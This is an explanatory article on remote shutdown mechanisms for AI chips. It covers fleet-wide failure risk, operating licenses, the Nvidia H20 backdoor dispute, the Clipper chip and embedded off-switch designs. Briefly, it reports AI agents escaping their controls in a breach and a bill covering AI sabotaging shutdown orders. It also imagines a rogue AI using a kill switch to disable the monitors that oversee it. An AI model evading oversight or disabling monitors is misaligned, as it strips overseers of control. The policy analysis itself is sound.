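# Remote Shutdown of AI Chips as a Risk to Whole Data Centers

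## What it means to switch off AI chips from a distance

Remote shutdown of an AI chip means making the processor stop working without physical access to it. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Some proposals for governing AI would let an outside body, such as a government agency or the chip's maker, shut down chips that are smuggled abroad or misused. The main security worry is that a mechanism able to stop one chip may be able to stop all of them. An attacker who steals the right secret could then shut them all down, as could an official acting under pressure or an engineer who makes a mistake.

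### Where the chip sits and who can reach it

A large data center holds tens of thousands of AI accelerators or more. A typical server has eight, along with one or two ordinary processors (the host) that run the operating system and assign work to the accelerators. Accelerators generally have no internet connection of their own, so anything sent from outside reaches them through the host or the server's management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board that lets operators restart, inspect and update the machine remotely, even when the server itself is off.

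Each accelerator also carries firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls it while it runs. Makers update firmware regularly to fix bugs and close security holes. To prevent others from installing their own versions, the maker signs each release, using a secret number called the signing key to compute a digital signature for the file. The chip uses a matching public number to check that the signature was made with that key, and it rejects any file that fails. The check doesn't test whether the update is safe or works properly. A release signed in the normal way passes on every chip of that model even if it has a serious bug, and so does a malicious release signed with a stolen key.

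Several parties can act on an accelerator remotely, but their powers differ. The chip maker holds the signing key and writes both the firmware and the driver (the host software that operates the accelerator), but it usually cannot push either into a customer's machine. It publishes them, and whoever runs the machine chooses when to install them. The server maker publishes the BMC's firmware in the same way. A cloud operator can remotely cut power to a rack, update a whole site or lock out a customer. An owner who keeps equipment in someone else's building has similar control over its own servers but depends on the building's operator for power and cooling.

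Some people can already stop a great many accelerators remotely, but mostly only those they own or run. The maker's key covers every chip of a model, whoever owns it, so the fleet is a more useful unit here than the company or the building. A fleet is all the chips that depend on the same maker, software, signing key or license authority (a body that would give chips permission to run). If two rival cloud companies on different continents bought the same accelerator, those chips belong to one fleet.

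### Bricking, and failing together

To brick a device is to make it stop working, whether recoverably or permanently. In the mildest case, the accelerator hangs and an operator restores it remotely by reloading good firmware through the BMC. In a worse case, the chip no longer responds to any remote tool because the fault has also disabled the software that would receive the repair, so a technician has to open the server and rewrite the memory that holds the firmware. Bricking is permanent when only a new part will fix it, for instance because a command has burned one of the chip's electronic fuses, tiny links that can change state only once. A remote disable path is any route by which someone away from the chip can do one of these things to it, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose.

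In a correlated failure, many devices fail together because they share a cause. If 100 data centers each have a 1% chance of going down in a given year, and the causes are local and independent (a burst pipe at one site, a transformer fire at another), the average is one outage a year. The chance that no site fails is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance that more than five fail in the same year is roughly 1 in 1,900, and the chance that all 100 do is $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$, which is small enough to ignore in planning.

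Now suppose that all 100 sites run accelerators that accept the same signed update, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a bad update that stops them all. The average is still one failed site a year, but all 100 sites now fail together, on average once in 100 years.

If sites fail independently, five spares would cover almost all failures. If one cause stops every site, the spares stop with the rest, unless they belong to a different fleet. Real data centers fall between these cases because they share some causes of failure and not others. Experience is also a poor guide to the risk. With an illustrative annual risk of 1%, the chance of ten years without trouble is about 90%, so a quiet decade hardly distinguishes a 1% risk from no risk.

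### Three ways to stop a chip

A stop command is a message that tells a working chip to shut down. An authorized person signs it, it travels over the network to the server, and the chip checks the signature and halts. The command works only if it arrives, so someone with a smuggled chip can disconnect the server from the internet and keep computing. The command is therefore least effective against the people it is meant to stop. An attacker targeting ordinary data centers, whose machines are connected, needs the signing key (or leverage over someone who has it) and a way to deliver the message widely.

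An expiring license is a signed permission to run for a limited time or amount of work. The chip itself checks the license and stops unless a new one arrives from the license authority. A smuggler can block a shutdown command by unplugging the network cable, but doing so also blocks new licenses, so the chip still stops. This also means an outage can happen without anyone sending a command. If the authority goes offline for longer than its licenses last, or a government orders it to stop issuing them, every chip that depends on it halts as its own license runs out.

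A bad firmware update can disable an accelerator that has no off-switch. The accelerator installs a properly signed release that contains a fault, or that an attacker wrote, and fails at the next restart or later. Makers need a way to repair firmware, and any mechanism that can replace firmware can also break it. Of these routes, this is the most likely to require a site visit, because a chip whose firmware cannot start may be unable to load a replacement. Operators have some protection because they choose when to install updates and can try a release on a few machines first.

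When a chip cannot complete a check it depends on, it fails closed if it stops working and fails open if it keeps working. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, relayed a Chinese accusation that the chip maker Nvidia had built in a remote switch. A commenter, David Leppik, pointed out that remote management would not work in a Chinese server farm that blocks outside connections, so the technology would either do nothing there or disable the chip entirely. A chip that fails open would therefore be no obstacle to a smuggler who keeps it disconnected, while one that fails closed would also shut down in a legitimate data center that loses its connection.

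Another commenter, Clive Robinson, suggested replacing the kill command with encrypted "stay alive" signals, the simplest form of the license idea, and added that such a system would be "as obvious as a punch on the nose". Blog comments carry no authority, but this one is easy to check by reasoning, because a chip that must regularly receive something from outside produces or requires traffic that a watchful owner will notice. A hidden license scheme is therefore much harder to imagine than an open one. A chip can also take a middle course between failing open and failing closed by running for a grace period before it stops. A longer grace period gives the authority more time to recover from a breakdown, but it also gives the smuggler more unlicensed computing.

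### Why anyone wants a switch

Smuggling is the example that comes up most often. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and once the hardware has left the country, enforcement depends largely on paperwork and investigators. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until November 23, 2026. Whether or not the allegations hold up, this timetable explains the appeal of a control built into the chip.

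A switch would also cover cases that don't involve smuggling. On November 16 Commerce issued an interim rule to close a gap that let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips through data centers overseas. Those chips can be in the location listed on their paperwork. Governments also change their minds about which sales to allow. As Lau and colleagues recount, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 11, 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. If those chips had shipped with a working switch, Washington could have reversed the approval after delivery. A Chinese buyer would see the same feature as a good reason not to buy. The chip bills now before Congress include the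 Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips.

The remaining reason is an emergency halt. If a training run or a deployed AI system threatened serious harm, and its operator could not or would not stop it, a government might want to shut down the hardware it runs on.

### Orders to shut down a model

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, covers AI models and services but not chips. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, to cut off or suspend its users, and to shut it down altogether. It would cover an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and only if the company offers the system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

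After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these abilities. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The company itself would carry out the order. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, and the government would have no universal switch.

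This difference matters a great deal for the risk to whole data centers. A company that obeys such an order stops one model, and its accelerators remain free for other work. The order affects only chips the company already controls, so it does nothing about smuggled accelerators abroad. A mistaken or malicious order could still do a lot of damage, since many businesses may depend on the same model. The bill would have the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But it would not create a key or authority that every chip of a given make depends on. The provision closest to hardware control covers throttling the computing power allocated to a model, which an operator can do with its existing scheduling software.

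The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, and that Lieu was pressing for passage before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not cover that breach, which began inside an internal evaluation, because it excludes incidents that happen in structured testing.

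### China's summons of Nvidia

Suspicion that the chips themselves contained a shutdown switch had already caused a diplomatic incident a year earlier. Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export limits in late 2023. Washington banned its sale in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways around a device's normal security controls) in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents.

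Translations differ on what the regulator alleged. In Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator says American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and for "remote shutdown" were already mature. The Xinhua report in China Daily (2025) is similar. In the news story that Schneier quoted, the allegation goes further: the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. A mature technology is ready to build into products but is not necessarily in those on sale. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, made the blunter claim that Nvidia chips could perform a remote shutdown through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

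Nvidia denied having any backdoors. The regulator gave neither a source nor evidence for its concerns, according to The Star's *Nvidia denies back-door features in its H20 chips* (2025), a reprint from the South China Morning Post. After Nvidia published a longer rebuttal in August, CPO Magazine still knew of no public evidence for the accusation. No teardown, captured message or firmware showing a backdoor in an H20 appears to have become public since.

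One of Schneier's commenters argued that anyone who took the story seriously would already be grinding down sample chips layer by layer to look for extra circuits. The lack of any published result is some evidence against the charge, but not strong evidence, because a shutdown function in firmware would need no unusual circuits, and a government that found a shutdown function could have reasons to keep quiet about it. The Sun Malaysia reported that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. Showing that a processor with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden is much harder than showing what it does.

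Geopolitechs traced the summons to American plans to verify the location of exported chips, which appeared in a bill before Congress and in the White House's AI Action Plan of that month. The passage it quotes from the plan is about location and does not mention shutdown, but the regulator treated the two together. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, though Geopolitechs thought fines might follow, of at most 500,000 yuan for a company. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its chips from their supply chains.

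## The case that any remote disable path endangers every data center

In August 2025, soon after the Chinese summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He was responding both to Beijing, which suspected that the chips already contained an off-switch, and to some people in Washington who wanted one built. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

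Reber's main argument is that a remote switch creates a single point of failure. Security engineers practice defense in depth, layering safeguards so that no one flaw can bring down a system. A switch that works from outside bypasses those layers, because anyone who gains access to it needs nothing else. Reber also calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown processor vulnerabilities, governments and industry moved quickly to eliminate the risk. They could not do the same with a mandatory switch, because removing it would defeat its purpose. He compares the switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a dealership keeps after selling a car.

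Nvidia's argument needs checking because the company has money at stake: a mandatory switch would put off Chinese buyers and raise its costs everywhere. Some parts of the argument are weaker than others. Much of the post attacks secret backdoors, but the main American proposals are for documented mechanisms that buyers would know about. Reber also lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the equipment that contains Nvidia GPUs. Most of that equipment would probably fall outside a mandate, since the draft of the Chip Security Act that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes covers data-center chips and excludes consumer hardware and edge devices. But a hospital that rents its image analysis from a cloud data center would still be exposed.

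The objection about user control still stands. A switch that owners could disable would not constrain them, just as it would not constrain a smuggler who disabled it, so any useful switch must work against the wishes of whoever holds the chip.

It is less clear that Congress is proposing a switch. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, said that the Chip Security Act provides for one. Luke O'Grady, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, made the narrower claim that the Senate bill would have officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Such a study falls short of an order to install switches, though O'Grady warned that a mandate could follow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism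 "such as a kill switch". The two sides may be reading different versions.

### The argument in steps

Without the politics, the objection runs as follows.

1. To catch smuggled or misused chips, the disable path must reach every chip of the controlled kind, including those in law-abiding data centers.
2. Whoever controls the path therefore controls the whole fleet.
3. No control is perfectly secure.
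4. So one compromise can stop every data center that uses those chips.

Makers would have to put the switch in every accelerator, because nobody knows at the time of sale which ones smugglers will divert. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued that the mechanism offers no protection if some sufficiently powerful GPUs lack it, because an adversary will use those. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, for chips that need a valid license to run. CNAS wants countries to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips have the mechanism. Wider coverage makes such a scheme work better against smugglers, but it also means more chips depend on it.

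Whether someone who controls the disable path can shut down the whole fleet depends on the design. They can if every chip accepts commands signed with a single key held by one person. Addressing each stop command to one serial number helps only a little, because a thief with the key can sign a million commands almost as easily as one. Splitting the power to sign among several parties helps more. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss a related idea for risky training runs, in which chips would start work only after several parties had signed. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorized person to open.

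Suppose three parties hold signing power, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of being hacked, bribed or coerced. If a stop command needs all three signatures, the chance that an attacker could forge one in a given year is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. But if the chips run on expiring licenses that need all three signatures, any one party can stop the fleet by refusing to sign, and the chance that at least one is compromised is $1 - 0.99^3$, about 3%. Requiring any two of the three signatures brings both risks to about 0.03%. That estimate is too low if the parties are three offices of the same government, which are hardly independent. Sastry and colleagues also raise a political concern, warning that a veto could concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party that has one.

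The claim that no control is perfectly secure has good support. One hardware-security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module it had obtained. These modules are hardened devices that store secret keys, and a license authority would probably keep its signing key in one. Academics interviewed for the same work said that chip companies rarely ask leading research labs to stress-test their products.

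Much of this evidence, however, concerns attackers who have physical possession of the device, as a smuggler would. Someone who wants to stop other people's chips must reach a module in a guarded room or accelerators in a locked building from a distance. Rohlf's analysis shows when this difference matters. He writes that if every chip shares the same software bug, an attack that works on one works on all of them and is cheap. If an attacker must extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment, the cost rises with every chip. Rohlf was writing about evading controls, but the same reasoning applies to shutdowns, provided that an attacker can reach the shared bug over a network.

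Accelerators have serious security flaws even without a remote off-switch. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack through the GPU that can give an intruder administrator-level access to the entire machine. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, concluded that GPU vulnerabilities can affect the security of the whole computing system, though he was not discussing off-switches.

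The numbered argument relies too heavily on the word "perfectly." No signing key is perfectly secure, including those that makers already use for firmware, so the same premise would also count against those keys. The danger depends on how likely a compromise is and how much it would shut down, and the argument includes neither figure.

The conclusion therefore holds only if attackers compromise something the whole fleet shares, such as a signing key or a license authority, and the shutdown spreads faster than operators can disconnect their machines. O'Grady goes further and warns that attackers could make all U.S.-manufactured semiconductors useless. That would take either one authority with power over every maker's chips or a separate break-in at each maker.

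Those who make the full argument publicly are mostly company officers, trade groups and policy advocates. Few if any independent hardware-security researchers appear to have made it under their own names in 2025 or 2026. Those who have written about these mechanisms tend to support them with conditions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reported on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They favor developing such mechanisms, including licenses that chips would need in order to run, but say that the protections may have to withstand attackers with a state's resources. They add that if AI comes to run essential services, successful attacks could cause significant harm and disruption.

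### Who might misuse the switch

An outside attacker with a stolen key would still have to reach the machines, as the intruders who disabled tens of thousands of Viasat satellite modems in 2022 did. Sastry and colleagues, who support using computing power to govern AI, warn that "malicious actors or even misaligned autonomous AI systems" (systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) could use a remote disable mechanism to shut down or manipulate computing infrastructure. This could cause large financial losses or, in some cases, endanger human life. They cite a 2010 paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria on off-switches in smart electricity meters, and conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Not every coauthor endorses every claim in the paper.

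The Hugging Face breach has made an AI attacker less hypothetical than it was in 2024. According to Axios, the agents involved escaped their intended controls and worked together. There is no public sign that they tried to disable anyone's chips. An AI system has little reason to disable the hardware it runs on, but it could have a reason to disable hardware its overseers use. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely partly on AI to watch for dangerous behavior by other AI systems, and those monitors also need accelerators. A rogue system that gained control of a switch meant to stop it could therefore use the switch to shut down the monitors.

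An engineer at the chip maker or an official at the license authority may be able to issue a valid command without breaking in, and so may anyone who can threaten or bribe one of them. Reber's car dealer with a remote control resembles a real case. In 2010 a man laid off by a Texas dealership used a former colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars, through a system the dealership had installed to make borrowers keep up their payments. Requiring two people to approve each command would make such revenge much harder, but it would do little against a group acting together or a superior who can order both to approve.

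A government that uses the switch as leverage poses a different problem, because it may be acting lawfully through the mechanism's intended controls. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised this worry in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, a reply to the CNAS proposal and a similar one from the research organization RAND. His example is an Indian technology company that buys 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the U.S. government could make the chips useless by refusing to renew their licenses, as the proposal intends. But buyers who had not resold their chips would know that Washington could do the same to them, and Castro thinks American customers would worry too.

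He also argues that if the United States would not accept a foreign off-switch in its own equipment, it should expect even close allies to resist an American one. The Biden administration had raised the possibility that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports.

Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, uses the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, to show how such fears can go beyond the facts. The jet has no secret kill switch, despite rumors that it does, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and targeting data that pass through the United States, which could cut them off. If AI chips had a real switch, the fear would be justified. Kellerman thinks that in wartime Washington could plausibly direct companies to disable chips remotely.

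Better security does not answer this objection, because foreign buyers fear even a switch that only Washington can operate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, treats the main objection to remote disablement as political, since a remote switch creates a single point of leverage that many states will reject. Any estimate of how many buyers would leave is a guess. China's reaction to the H20 is some evidence, but Beijing already wanted to rely less on American chips. ITI, a technology trade group, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even a government tracking mandate without a disable switch would push core customers toward other suppliers.

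Operator error may be the most likely cause of trouble because it requires no motive. Someone could attach the wrong list of serial numbers to a stop command, or let a certificate expire, causing new licenses to fail the chips' checks. Protections against theft don't prevent these mistakes, because the person is authorized and the signature is genuine. A second approver helps only if that person checks the contents and not just the sender's name. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers through its normal channel.

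### The Clipper chip

Reber and O'Grady both cite the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the U.S. National Security Agency developed and the government announced in 1993. It was meant to keep calls private from everyone except investigators with legal authority. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. For every call, the chip sent a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained that call's temporary key encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Investigators could collect the two halves, recover the temporary key and listen. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block passed a check.

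In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to defeat that check. The check used a 16-bit checksum, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could feed random blocks to his own chip until one passed, then send that one in place of the real block. The receiving chip would accept it, the conversation would stay encrypted, and investigators would find nothing usable in the block. The search took about 40 minutes on average on the hardware Blaze tested, which was too slow for setting up a phone call but practical for some other uses.

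Blaze's attack let users block the government's access but gave strangers no way to listen in, so O'Grady is wrong to write that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the government's backdoor. The closest equivalent for AI chips would be a smuggler forging a license to keep computing. The attack is evidence that the people such controls target can evade them, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could turn the controls against everyone.

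Clipper also differs from an off-switch in that it put secrecy at risk rather than availability. A thief who copied the escrowed keys could have listened unnoticed for years, and no later repair would have made those conversations private again. Owners would notice a shutdown at once and could usually recover if the chips were not permanently damaged, but they would all have to recover at the same time.

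The escrow arrangement itself is a better parallel, since two agencies held the keys to every chip, much as a license authority would. It was never really tested, because only one commercial phone ever included the chip, as O'Grady notes. Clipper's commercial failure gives some support to Castro's prediction about buyers, although its customers could do without it more easily than AI companies can do without fast accelerators.

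### The smartphone dispute of 2014

In 2014 California lawmakers, alarmed by phone robberies, debated a bill to require a remote lock that would make a stolen smartphone useless. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed it, arguing that the bill left unclear who could trigger the lock, so criminals or the police might use it too. Police use was a concern because in 2011 San Francisco's transit system had cut mobile service in its stations to hinder a protest. The law passed that August and applied to phones made from July 2015. It let owners turn the lock off and made any government use subject to an existing state rule that generally requires a court order before officials interrupt communications service.

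Locks of this kind are now standard on iPhones and most Android phones. Apple introduced its lock in September 2013. Officials who had campaigned for such locks reported that over the next year, before the California law took effect, iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, though other causes may have contributed. Attackers have abused the locks, mostly one account at a time. In May 2014, extortionists remotely locked the iPhones of people in Australia and demanded payment. There is no well-known case of an attacker using a phone maker's lock to disable phones across its customer base. This is reassuring, but only mildly if such attacks would be rare anyway.

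Reber rejects the comparison with phones because features like remote wipe are optional and under the user's control. He is right about control, which is the most important difference. A phone lock protects the owner, who controls it through their own account, so a stolen password usually exposes only one person's devices. With a switch for smuggled AI chips, someone other than the owner would control every chip at once.

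A closer parallel came in September 2021, when press reports described Xiaomi phones locking in Cuba, Iran and other places where the Chinese company did not officially sell them. Xiaomi said that it had acted against smuggling, that the locks were temporary, and that owners could have their phones unlocked. The maker controlled the locks, as a chip maker would, and those locked out included ordinary customers who had bought their phones from a reseller.

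## The case that chips can carry a safe off-switch

In most of the detailed proposals for an off-switch, a chip needs a fresh license to keep running, and the authority stops it by withholding the license rather than by sending a stop command. This weakens the objection's inference that whoever controls the path controls the fleet. A thief who stole a key for signing stop commands could halt other people's chips, but in most designs a thief who stole the license-signing key could only issue more licenses, which would help smugglers and leave law-abiding data centers running. The chips would still halt if the authority stopped issuing licenses for any reason, but a stolen key alone would not cause that.

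### When detection is not enough

Proponents start with cases in which finding a misused chip isn't enough to stop its use. A company that traces its stolen servers to the next town can call the police, but if a government learns that 10,000 restricted chips are running in an uncooperative country, complaints or trade penalties won't stop the chips from running. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licenses for exports to countries where theft or re-export is more likely, because a diverted chip would soon lose much of its value.

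Licensing also forces a smuggler to keep deceiving officials, because someone must file a plausible application for every renewal. When enforcement relies on paperwork, a smuggler may need to mislead them only once, at the time of sale. James Petrie adds in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that a regulator could stop licensing chips that inspectors found missing. Petrie, who wrote the two most detailed designs for such an off-switch, has been affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential threats.

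In an emergency, the danger comes from what the chips are computing, regardless of who owns them. Petrie imagines a leading AI lab discovering that a typical method of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. Other developers, some of them abroad and unwilling to stop, might be using the same method. If their chips already needed licenses, regulators could withhold renewals while deciding what to do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call this a "controllable pause button". They point out that it would work even in air-gapped data centers, which have no outside network connection, because staff can carry licenses in on physical media. One coauthor is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

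The pause would take effect only after a chip had used up its licenses. The example license in Petrie's 2024 design allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-center GPU. A chip that had just started its license would keep running for that week, or longer if its owner had saved spare licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. A halt on this timescale could interrupt a training run that takes months, but it would come too late to stop an attack that takes hours.

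Theft and emergencies also call for different powers. To deal with theft, the authority needs to refuse to renew particular chips and can renew the rest automatically. A general pause in an emergency means refusing everyone at once, including the cloud providers that hospitals and banks depend on, unless the authority can tell dangerous computing from the rest. People who want an off-switch for emergencies are therefore arguing for the fleet-wide shutdown that critics fear, controlled by people trusted to use it well.

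### Operating licenses

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current operating license. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, and could enforce other legally required verification by denying a license to any owner who would not take part.

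CNAS presents this partly as an alternative to wider export bans. If Washington could enforce limits on a particular buyer after the sale, it would have less reason to cut off whole countries, and American firms would lose fewer customers. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to promise firms better access to export markets if they build the required security features. CNAS also rejects secret monitoring and insecure back doors. That answers Reber's complaint about hidden access but not his complaint about user control, since the license exists to constrain the owner.

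If someone found a security flaw, the CNAS module could force users to install the fix, which would stop a smuggler from staying on a vulnerable version. But data centers today can protect themselves by trying an update on a few machines first, and a rule that chips must run the latest firmware would prevent this unless it allowed enough time for trials.

RAND published a proposal ten days later, in a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, focuses on export controls and the attacks that such mechanisms might face. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, explain that the scheme, called offline licensing, combines a license that grants a quantity of work, a meter that measures the work done, and a throttle that takes effect when the quantity runs out. The meter could count elapsed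 time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttle could stop the chip or only slow it down, perhaps by restricting a single function such as memory transfers.

"Offline" means that the chip can check a license without a network connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed AI agents, describes the same arrangement as a slow cycle in which the authority signs licenses and a fast one in which the chip meters its own work, so no computation has to wait for a reply from the authority.

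Parts of this technology are already in commercial use. Intel sells licenses that unlock functions on some server processors, under the name Intel On Demand. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps ensure they run only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Apple's update system is an even closer match. When an iPhone installs a new operating system, it sends Apple its chip's unique number and a fresh random number, and Apple's server signs a reply that covers both. Apple does this for more than a billion phones, which shows that a company can sign permissions for individual devices at very large scale. But a phone needs the reply only to install software, so it keeps working if Apple's server goes down, while an accelerator under an operating license would not.

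### How the embedded design works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single security module with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block makes its own check and controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, which Petrie calls the block's essential logic. For example, a block might do some of the chip's addition, or route data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address.

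1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero, so its essential logic does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner's systems send them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and checks that the license matches its nonce.
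5. If the license is valid, the block adds a specified amount to its usage allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block authorizes. At zero, the essential logic stops until another valid license arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from saving one license and reusing it forever, because the next request contains a different nonce. Each nonce is 128 bits long. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would use about 36 trillion licenses in five years. The chance that a new nonce would match one of those licenses is about $10^{-25}$.

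Taking the chip apart doesn't help an attacker forge licenses either, because the block contains only the public key.

Petrie calls each block a deadman's switch, after the control that a train driver must keep pressing to prevent the brakes from coming on. Each block stops by itself when its license runs out, without needing a signal. He chose this arrangement because the authority may not know where a smuggled chip is and can't count on a stop command reaching a chip that the owner keeps offline. Building a radio receiver into every chip wouldn't help, since the owner could put the server in a metal enclosure that blocks the signal.

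### Why thousands of blocks are hard to unlock

The blocks are small because signature checks can use compact circuits. Petrie cites one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Petrie uses that percentage to estimate how much of the chip's area the blocks would take up.

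If a chip has a single security module, an attacker needs one successful attack to unlock it. One possible tool is a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire the circuits inside a chip. Petrie notes that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve. He would also place the security circuits right beside the logic they control, so that a slip would ruin both. Unlocking 10,000 chips one block at a time would take 100 million successful edits, or 10,000 per chip.

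Suppose an attacker could bypass any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 would be $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that a single locked block makes the chip useless. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must get past every block and in another that a majority would be enough. If the chip still worked with a tenth of its blocks locked, the same attacker would almost always succeed. Chip makers already sell processors with some faulty units turned off, so a partly locked chip could be worth having. Petrie would address this by auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path through the chip.

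The calculation also assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. But ten thousand copies of one circuit share any design flaw, and a weakness in the signature method could unlock them all at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

The version without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. Each request is for 50 randomly chosen bits. After 100 licenses, one every few weeks for five years, an eavesdropper might have seen half of the secret. On average, they would then know 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and have to guess the rest. That could take $2^{25}$ attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt a second. This is much weaker than a digital signature, but an attacker who broke the signature method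 would still have to defeat these blocks separately.

### The firmware version

Petrie's 2024 design puts the whole license check in the accelerator's firmware, so it could work on chips that already exist. Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, grants a number of clock cycles and carries a license number. At start-up the chip looks for a license with its own device number, a valid signature, a sensible allowance of cycles and a license number higher than any it has used. It records the new number, counts down the cycles as it works, and halts at zero unless it has another license. Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. Unused cycles are lost when the chip powers off.

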